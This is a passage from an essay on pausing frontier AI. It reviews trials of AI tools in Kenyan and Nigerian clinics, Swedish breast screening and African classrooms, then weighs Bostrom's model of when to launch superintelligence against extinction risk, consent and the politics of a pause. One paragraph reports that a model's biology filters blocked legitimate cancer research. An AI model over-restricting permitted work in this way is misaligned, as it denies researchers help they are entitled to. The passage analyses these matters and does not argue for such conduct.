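While the officer fills in a patient's record, a program called AI Consult sends the notes to an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and shows a green tick, a yellow comment or a red warning. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning but can ignore the advice. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would normally have sent home. She credits the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

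*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study funded by OpenAI, covered about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, had the AI tool. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

These doctors judged what the clinicians had written, not whether the patients got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured patient outcomes, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

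The raw percentages are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI patients but only 401 of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could range from 13 fewer failures to one more. If the estimate of five is right, AI would prevent about 2,000 failures a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. If the effect is zero, AI would have improved the clinics' records without improving patients' health.

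The notes improved again, but the patients didn't clearly benefit. One reason is that about 98% of them did well anyway, which left little to improve. Another is that the officers often didn't take the advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so. The officers followed the advice completely in just 20% of these cases, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72%.

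In the first month of Penda's earlier study, treatment errors fell by only about 4%. Penda then made the software faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved. Over the following weeks, the reduction was 13%. The estimates are too imprecise to show that these changes tripled the effect, but they still support Kokotajlo's view that people can get more out of a model without changing the model itself.

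Running the tool's model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Penda would have to subtract the cost of software, support and training from that saving.

### When better notes don't mean better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgement of doctors who read patients' notes with that of doctors who had met the patients, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A doctor at the clinic separately saw and treated each patient and rated both versions of the plan. For 491 of the patients, the doctor didn't know which version had been revised.

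The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests didn't show an improvement either. With AI advice, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

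Like a person reading the notes, the model can check whether a diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom. That explains only part of the result, because the model's advice still fell well short of the doctors' plans when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctors had recorded. Its suggestions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's choice of tests and drugs as towards it. The health workers were barely better than chance at picking the helpful suggestions, so their review did little to filter out the bad ones.

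Frontier models from 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o, so they might do better in both countries. But neither study is evidence that a model's exam results predict how much healthier patients will be.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence is stronger for a specialist system that helps radiologists read mammograms. In 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

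*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening has missed them and before the next is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was mainly meant to test whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and it ruled that out. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

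Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Detecting more cancers doesn't always help, because some would never have made the woman ill. Interval cancers are a better measure of health, since they show what screening missed. Researchers would have to follow the women for many more years to find out whether fewer of them die.

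The saving in radiologists' time is large enough to matter by itself. A hospital with too few radiologists could use that time to clear its backlog or read other scans. Hospitals could keep using this software under any of the pauses described so far, because it is narrow and already existed in 2021.

### Time to test the tools

Few medical AI tools have had trials like these. A report in the medical journal JAMA, whose contributors included several Stanford professors, warned that the health effects of such tools often go unmeasured. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration can clear a tool without requiring evidence that it makes patients healthier.

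One obstacle is that a model often changes before a trial of it ends. The Penda trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and its results came out in the summer of 2026. By then OpenAI had released several stronger models, so hospital managers had to guess whether the results applied to the model they could buy.

A freeze would solve this problem. Researchers could spend three years testing a model on 100,000 patients, roughly the number that Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as deaths. Hospitals could then adopt the same model for the uses that had worked and drop it for the others. They could no longer hope that next year's model would fix a tool that doesn't help.

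### AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

Learning is easier to measure than health because researchers can test every pupil. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the World Bank in Nigeria. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. In both trials, pairs of pupils shared a computer or tablet while a teacher set the task and supervised.

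| | Nigeria, 2024 | Sierra Leone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Nine public secondary schools with computer labs | 12 government-supported junior secondary schools |
| AI model | Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Planned use | Twelve 90-minute sessions after school | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks |
| Average gain | 0.23 standard deviations in English | 0.26 standard deviations in maths |
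| Who gained most | Girls, better-off pupils and those with higher marks | Pupils who were already good at maths |

A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A pupil in the middle of the group who gained 0.26 standard deviations would then score higher than about 60% of the others.

The Nigerian result partly reflects extra study. Pupils in the programme could attend up to 18 more hours of supervised English, so some would probably have improved with a textbook and a good teacher. De Simone and colleagues calculate that the programme was worth 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but that figure is high partly because pupils learn so little in an ordinary year.

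In Sierra Leone, the AI lessons replaced ordinary maths lessons, and teachers in both groups had the same training, so the trial is a better test of the AI itself. But it covered only 48 classrooms, and the true gain could be as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.49. Google also has an interest in the result, although an outside organisation wrote the exams.

Weaker pupils gained much less. By the trial's estimate, a pupil who began one standard deviation below the average in maths would have gained about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.45 for one who began equally far above it. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation hold pupils back. They don't expect more accurate models alone to fix this, so the remedy would be better lessons, which teachers could work on during a pause.

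The way pupils use AI also matters. De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish study which found that AI could harm long-term learning when students relied on it too heavily. In Sierra Leone, pupils mainly sought a direct answer in only 5% of their conversations, probably because teachers planned the lessons and Gemini was set up to ask questions. A teenager doing homework alone with an ordinary chatbot may ask for the answer more often.

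If gains like these lasted, they would eventually raise incomes, since people who can read and calculate well tend to earn more. But a 13-year-old who gets an AI tutor in 2027 won't start work until the 2030s.

### Weather forecasts for farmers

Farmers could benefit sooner, without needing a computer. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The timing matters because farmers who sow too early may lose their seed if the rain stops again, while sowing too late shortens the growing season.

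The number of messages doesn't show that harvests improved. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which the economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave a long-range monsoon forecast to some of 250 Indian villages, chosen at random. Farmers who learned that the rain would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. The experiment didn't use today's AI weather models, so it shows that farmers act on forecasts they trust, but not how much AI adds to those forecasts. AI weather models are specialist models that cost little to run once trained, so a pause on general AI need not affect them.

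### From faster work to higher incomes

Software developers have taken up AI faster than almost anyone, so their work should show early signs of higher output. At one firm, the number of pull requests (code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check) rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. But customers don't benefit from those changes until the company releases the software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match, so users may have gained even less.

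A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and deciding what to build, checking it and fixing it take the other 64%. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a release takes

0.36 / 2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, so the team can make about 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could make only about 56% more.

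This helps the case for a pause in one respect. A better coding model would add little for this team, which would gain more by using existing models to speed up testing and review. But reorganising a company is slow, and a frozen model may not be reliable enough to take over the checking.

Profits show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Profit is a poor measure of living standards, because competition may force a company to pass its savings on to customers, and a company can also raise profits by cutting staff. Still, if AI had already made most firms much more productive, more of them would probably have reported an effect on profit.

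Whether workers share in the gains depends partly on how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) compares programming with farming. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, but demand for software grew so much that the United States had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970. American farms also became more productive, but people can eat only so much, and by 2020 there were a quarter as many farm jobs as in 1940. AI in health care might follow the pattern of programming, since many people now get less care than they need. Demand for routine insurance paperwork probably won't grow in the same way.

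### What slow adoption means for a pause

In July 2026, 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, half of firms would use it by about March 2031. Each firm counts equally in these figures, whatever its size, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher.

Low adoption supports Kokotajlo's claim. If the firms that don't yet use AI could gain as much as those that do, the economy would keep benefiting from existing models for years. Many firms that have adopted AI use it for only a few tasks, so they could also find more uses for it. A pause might persuade some managers to stop waiting for the next model and train their staff on the current one.

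But some firms may have tried AI and found that it didn't help them. A plumber could use a chatbot to write invoices, but she spends most of her day fixing pipes. The firms that adopted AI early probably had the most to gain, so later adopters may gain less. The obstacles that slow adoption now, such as old software, legal worries or a lack of trained staff, would also remain during a pause.

Slow adoption also makes each year's gain smaller. If full use of existing models would make the economy 10% larger, reaching that level over 20 years would add about half a percentage point to growth each year. Cuéllar and colleagues note that earlier technologies, such as broadband and mobile phones, spread more slowly than technologists predicted but had wider effects. Even if Kokotajlo is right about 20 years, people could see little change in the first two.

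### What poor countries would need besides the model

The first to gain would be people who work or receive care in places that already have computers, digital records and technical support. In rich countries, these places include offices and hospitals like those in the Swedish trial. In poorer countries, they are more likely to be private city clinics than village health posts. The places with the most to gain are often the hardest to equip. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that AI might help more where care is worse than at Penda, which already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback.

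Electricity is the most basic need. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none, according to the International Energy Agency. De Simone and colleagues chose Nigerian schools with computer labs, but power cuts and lost internet connections were still common during lessons. Penda's internet connections were good enough to use a model in a distant data centre, but its engineers had to rewrite the program because replies came too slowly. Smaller models that run on a phone or a local computer would help, though they contain less knowledge.

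AI also doesn't remove the need for staff. Cuéllar and colleagues argue that it could make scarce expertise more widely available, for example by helping nurses do work that now requires a doctor. But someone still has to examine the child, take the blood sample and give the injection. The red warnings at Penda were useful only when the clinic had the right test or drug and the clinician acted on them. African countries would still need more teachers, since both tutoring trials depended on teachers to run the sessions.

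Language barriers may be harder to overcome during a pause. Schools and clinics in Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone do much of their work in English, which suits today's models. But many patients and younger children are more comfortable in Hausa, Krio or Kikuyu, for which developers have far less text and recorded speech. Most medical training data also come from rich countries, so a model may misjudge which diseases are likely in a Kenyan clinic or suggest a test the clinic doesn't have.

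Health workers and schools could collect local data at any time, but developers would have to train a model further to build those data into it. A ban on all training would prevent this and leave speakers of smaller languages with the models' present weaknesses. MIRI's proposed limits would allow some further training without approval, and even for a large open model, that would probably be enough to cover all the digital text in most African languages.

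## The moral case for waiting and the cost in lives

During a pause, people will die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured. Limited systems could save some of them but probably not all, and this may be the hardest moral objection for supporters of a pause to answer. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, describes this objection as the idea of an "invisible graveyard". Nobody can identify the patients an earlier cure would have saved, but on this view anyone who slows AI down is letting them die.

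The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the objection in mathematical form. He asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if they consider only the interests of those already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he doesn't regard waiting as safe. He compares the launch to bypass surgery for severe heart disease, which might kill the patient right away or give him many more years. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up over time.

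### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Let L0 be the number of years people have left on average without it, and L1 the number they would have with it. Let p be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. If people launch, they can expect (1 − p) × L1 more years on average, and if they don't, they can expect L0. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

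(1 − p) × L1 > L0, or p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because average life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L1, he supposes that superintelligence would let doctors reverse ageing, so that everyone had the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The limit is therefore

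1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, L1 would be 60 and the limit would be 33%.

When a reader objected to the 97% in an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to show that such a risk was acceptable. The formula only shows when launching raises average life expectancy. It doesn't account for how the gains and losses are distributed, and it counts 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. As Bostrom points out, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. The formula also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

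### How long to wait for safer AI

In Bostrom's fuller models, researchers reduce the risk every year while people continue to die. He also discounts the value of future years by 3% a year, supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and gives each extra year less weight the more years a person already has.

With the first two adjustments, a person's remaining life is worth about 18.2 units without superintelligence and 65.1 with it. For the third, Bostrom raises both numbers to the power 0.74. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to

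1 − (18.2/65.1)^0.74 ≈ 61%.

The table shows some of the optimal waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives under these assumptions. The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 50% risk to 45%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
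| 1% | Launch at once | 4 days | 4.4 years | 46 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, so a short wait is enough. If it doesn't improve at all, waiting doesn't reduce the risk, and the best choice is to go ahead immediately, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies. Many people would take that result as a reason to doubt the model's assumptions.

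Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects rapid safety progress for some weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, after which the easy problems run out. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many cases it is best to speed up development to build the system sooner, and it is often best to then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

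In another version, researchers test the finished system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and Bostrom adds that they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

A freeze at the 2026 level would be almost the opposite of his advice, since it would stop development before the stage at which he expects safety research to achieve the most. But his advice works only if people can stop at that stage. The leading companies are only months apart, so any one of them could pause alone only briefly. Governments could coordinate a longer pause, but they would have to arrange it beforehand, while the companies were still racing. An earlier pause gives up some of the benefit of studying the real system but improves the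 chance of stopping at all.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted national security, AI work could move from civilian companies to the military, and a temporary halt could become permanent. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

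### What limited systems change

Bostrom's case for haste rests on the number of people who die each year, which a medical breakthrough could reduce. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut the death rate from ageing by 90% in five years' time, without superintelligence. If they then waited 50 years to launch superintelligence, they would face five years of today's mortality and 45 years at about a tenth of it, which is equivalent to less than ten years at today's rate. Bostrom accepts that less advanced or specialised AI could produce such a breakthrough, but he doubts that it would come quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials.

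A critic in the online discussion complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although it would greatly change his results. The question matters even more for plans that keep limited systems running, since these are meant to lower mortality during the pause.

A simple illustration shows how much difference they could make. Suppose people could launch superintelligence now with a probability p of killing everyone. If the launch went well, everyone would live a very long time. Let m be the share of people who die in an ordinary year. If they launch now, each person survives with probability 1 − p. If they wait a year and the risk falls by d, each person must first survive the year and then the launch, with probability (1 − m)(1 − p + d). For small values, waiting is better if

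d > m(1 − p).

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With the risk p at 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than 0.0075 × 0.9, or about 0.68 percentage points. This is the break-even point because about 56 million of the people who die during the year would have survived an immediate launch, and lowering the risk by 0.68 points saves the same number of lives on average.

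If limited AI cut mortality by a fifth, to 0.6%, the bar would fall to 0.54 points. If criminals or armies killed enough people with the same AI to raise mortality by a fifth, the bar would rise to 0.81 points. The last column of the table shows the case in which researchers reduce the risk by a tenth of its current level every year.

| Yearly mortality during the wait | Fall in risk that justifies one more year, from 10% | How long it pays to wait |
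|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.81 points | 2 years |
| 0.75% | 0.68 points | 4 years |
| 0.60% | 0.54 points | 6 years |

These numbers are only illustrative. A fifth of all deaths is about 12 million a year, more than the almost 10 million that the Center for Humane Technology attributes to cancer. Nothing in the evidence on existing systems suggests they could prevent that many within a few years. But nobody can launch superintelligence today. If it would otherwise arrive in 2032, most of the lives lost to a two-year pause from 2027 would be lost between 2032 and 2034, when some medicines that limited AI helped find might already be in use.

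The calculation also counts only people now alive, treats every death as equally bad, and assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that a successful launch would prevent every later death. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, the physician Emilia Javorsky argued that superintelligence may not be able to cure cancer in the way its developers describe. If half the people who die during the wait would have died that year even after a successful launch, the bar would fall by about half.

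The bar would be higher under other assumptions. Bostrom uses a yearly mortality of 2.5%, or 1 divided by the 40 remaining years of life he assumes, which puts the bar at 2.25 points. That rate is too high for next year because the world's population is young. But the people now alive will grow old, so today's 0.75% is too low for a long pause.

The conclusion would reverse if safety didn't improve during the pause. Limited systems can reduce the number of deaths during the wait, but only progress in safety research can justify the deaths that remain. A pause would make matters worse if it ended in a faster and more dangerous race.

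### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, here those now alive. The view is attractive because someone who is never born isn't there to miss anything. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that no existing person is worse off if we decline to create someone who would have had a good life. Pummer defends one version of the view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. He asks whether any particular person could have a self-interested objection to an act. A drowning stranger could object to not being rescued, but someone who would have been happy could not object to never being created.

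On an impersonal view, by contrast, people who might live in the future also count. Human extinction is then far worse than eight billion deaths, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. Philosophy, et cetera's *Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) supports this with an example in which everyone becomes sterile but otherwise lives as before, so humanity ends when they die. They would be unhappy about it, but most of us think the end of humanity would be a much greater loss than their unhappiness.

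Impersonal views have problems too. If the number of possible future people is large enough, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the lives of all today's cancer patients. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects on different grounds, arguing that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the loss wouldn't be astronomical because intelligent life from Earth could still spread across the universe. This assumes that a future of AIs without people would be worth something, so it won't persuade somebody who wants human beings in particular to continue or who doubts that AIs have experiences.

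There are options between the extremes. In Bostrom's basic model, which leaves out the three adjustments, a fairly modest concern for later generations could justify waiting long enough to halve the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. People who consider only their own life expectancy should launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%, and can then expect 774 more years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

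Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. In the discussion printed with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can usefully work out the consequences of one part at a time. That approach is reasonable, but a reader who gives any weight to future generations can't adopt the waiting times in his tables.

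### Whether anyone may accept the risk for everyone

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, hardly any of whom it would have asked. Häggström asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population rather than from everyone, since a single refusal could otherwise block the launch forever.

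A critic in the discussion had made a similar point about the surgery comparison. Bostrom replied that people can study the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects that the actual decision process won't be ideal or fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way people might want to push the decision.

This reply justifies doing the calculation but doesn't answer the objection about consent. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will wrongs her even if she recovers. If the same is true of superintelligence, its developers could present a favourable calculation to the public as an argument for launching, but they would still need the public's consent.

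A pause also imposes a delay on people who haven't agreed to it. A man with a fatal nerve disease might gladly accept a 10% risk of death for a chance of a cure, but launching the AI would also expose a healthy child on the other side of the world to that risk. A majority vote wouldn't be entirely fair to him either, since most voters are healthy and can wait longer. Supporters of a pause can reply that people can still launch the AI after a pause but can't undo extinction. The man may die before the pause ends, however, which would be just as irreversible for him.

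### Who gains and who loses

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may die during a ten-year wait, while a 20-year-old will probably survive it and then face a safer launch. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. He argues that if society gives extra weight to its worst-off members, it should therefore launch sooner.

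Bostrom considers several replies. One is that people in poor countries might seem better able to wait because their populations are younger, but on average they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. Another is that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

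However, his models assume that everyone would get the longer life. Suppose the treatment reached only a third of people. Average life expectancy after a launch would still be about 490 years, and the simple formula would still allow a risk of 92%. But the other two-thirds would face that risk and gain nothing, so no level of risk would be in their interest. Poor and sick people might well be among them, and then the argument that an early launch helps the worst-off would fail. Drugs developed with limited systems might also fail to reach poor countries, but people there would not have faced a risk of extinction for the sake of those drugs.

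A reader found a more disturbing consequence in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that p can also mean the expected share of people who die. The simple formula then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would consider the plan monstrous, yet the gamble seems worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the plan's survivors could still have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would also leave people very unequal. Both are good points, but the formula doesn't account for them.

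### What people want besides more years

People also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. One critic in the discussion mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Häggström thinks an ordinary person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He gives no survey evidence for this, and a person's answer might depend a great deal on how ill they were. But it is plausible that most people would accept far less risk than Bostrom's tables allow.

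Bostrom considered some of these wishes. He expects people's concern for each other roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He set aside the wish for humanity to continue, which he may discuss in a later paper.

Another critic argued that if every earlier generation had reasoned this way, each would have been willing to gamble humanity's whole future on a small chance of living for centuries, and we might not be here. Bostrom could answer that no earlier generation had such a promising chance, but his simple formula doesn't require a very promising one. By that formula, even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is better than a certain 40.

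The models also include no outcome worse than death. A commenter worried about a future in which a few powerful people control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If outcomes like that are at all likely, people have a reason to wait that the count of deaths doesn't include.

### What sick people are owed during a pause

Emma Pierson, the AI professor with a high inherited risk of cancer, hopes for delays in the development of superhuman AI, even though she has personal reasons to want faster progress. She is 35, and her risk of breast cancer by age 40 is one in four. Her mother, who carries the same mutation, had breast cancer at 45. A few weeks before Pierson wrote her essay for The Atlantic, surgeons removed her ovaries to lower her risk of cancer. The operation brought on immediate menopause and left her unable to bear children naturally.

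She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, and she also makes a moral argument for waiting. She would welcome more powerful AI if its only effect were to cure cancer, but the same systems would change much else, and she thinks society isn't ready. Her example is the release of Claude Fable 5, whose biology filters at first made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days after the release, the US government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. A writer in The Argument has similar worries, and is not fully convinced by the arguments about extinction but thinks the dangers to jobs and education are serious enough to worry about.

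Pierson's essay shows that someone with a lot to gain from a cure can reasonably choose to wait, but it can't settle the matter for others. Pierson has had an operation that lowers her risk, and she may live for decades. A patient whose cancer has already spread may have no such option, and Pierson's willingness to wait doesn't weaken that patient's claim to a cure.

A pause might make little difference to that patient, however. If she has eight months to live, a new drug would almost certainly come too late, because trials take years. Someone who learns at 45 that he has a slow, incurable disease has more reason to object. He might live another 15 years, so a delay of two or three years could determine whether he lives to receive a treatment.

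People disagree about whether a pause would harm a patient who dies waiting for a cure or merely fail to help him. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper argued that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Another replied that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient on the table. A legally enforced pause is closer to the second case, since it stops people who are willing to continue. But the surgeon endangers nobody else. Governments already restrict useful research that might endanger the public, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous, an example given by a reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution*. If the risk to others is large enough, a government may be justified in stopping the work, but it would still owe something to the patients whose treatment it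 delays.

The most obvious obligation is to make full use of the AI that remains legal. The same reader argued that people don't have to choose between racing to build superintelligence and stopping AI altogether. That is a good answer to the patient only if somebody pays for the trials, trains the specialist models and gets the treatments to hospitals. A government that paused frontier AI but left its medical research budget unchanged would be asking him to wait while doing little to help him.

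Delays caused by the rules could also lead to deaths. Suppose inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty held up the training of a medical model for six months. If the model would eventually lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year, the delay could result in 5,000 deaths. Inspectors might still be right to spend that long reviewing a model that could design viruses, but they should have to give a reason. Governments could also give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs, since these patients can accept the risk for themselves without exposing anyone else.

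Patients also deserve evidence that the pause is achieving something. In the illustration above, another year of waiting is justified only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about two-thirds of a percentage point, and nobody can measure that risk so precisely. Governments could still publish a yearly account of what safety researchers had learned and set dates by which they had to renew or end the pause. If researchers had learned almost nothing in three years, the man with the slow disease could fairly ask why he should wait a fourth.

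Bostrom points out a further danger for people like him. Those who control the launch may always be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few more decades will always suit them. By the time they grow old, younger people with the same reason to wait will have replaced them. Patients could have seats on the body that reviews the pause, which would at least have to hear them before each renewal.

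## Political support, opposition and the pressure to restart

Patients waiting for a cure might want a pause to end. Companies, investors, workers and governments would also press for changes, and a pause can't begin without the support of at least some of them. Leaving limited AI in use is partly a way to win that support. In August 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who devised the three-property test for tool AI, openly paired a call for governments to pause advanced AI with a promise of scientific breakthroughs from "controllable AI tools", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

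### Something in return for restraint

A company that stopped training could keep selling access to its existing models. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), an economic model by a blogger who owns AI shares, gives a rough idea of what that is worth. It assumes that an international agency drastically limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Without the pause, the blogger expects AI revenue to grow from $930 billion in 2027 to $1.52 trillion in 2028. With the pause, 2028 revenue would be $911 billion, 2% less than in 2027. The industry would keep nearly all its income but lose the growth its investors were counting on. Companies would much prefer this to a shutdown, but they would rather have no pause at all, so being allowed to keep selling access will probably tempt them only once they expect some restriction anyway.

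Under a pause that allowed limited AI, voters would keep the tools they already use. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A pause that switched off chatbots would take something away from many people who might otherwise support it.

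Most governments have no frontier programme to stop. They would have to promise not to start or host one, and in return they could ask for approved models, computing power to run them and training for their staff. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, which is consistent with this exchange. MIRI's draft treaty offers these countries less, because the United States or China could veto their medical exemptions.

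China would probably also ask for an end to American limits on chip exports. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two countries to work out joint guidelines on AI risk, but it also recommends tightening the export limits to lengthen the American lead. The United States would then be asking China for restraint while giving it less access to chips than it has now.

### What Americans tell pollsters

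In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. Of these, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

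About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. President Trump's main argument against slowing down therefore appeals to one of the public's lower priorities. His opponents don't clearly benefit, though, because 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

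CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances. Writing in Townhall, Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, cites a September poll in which a majority, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development, but he doesn't name the pollster. Both results could be right, since a person can want slower AI in general and no superintelligence at all. Neither shows whether voters would accept a halt that let them keep today's tools.

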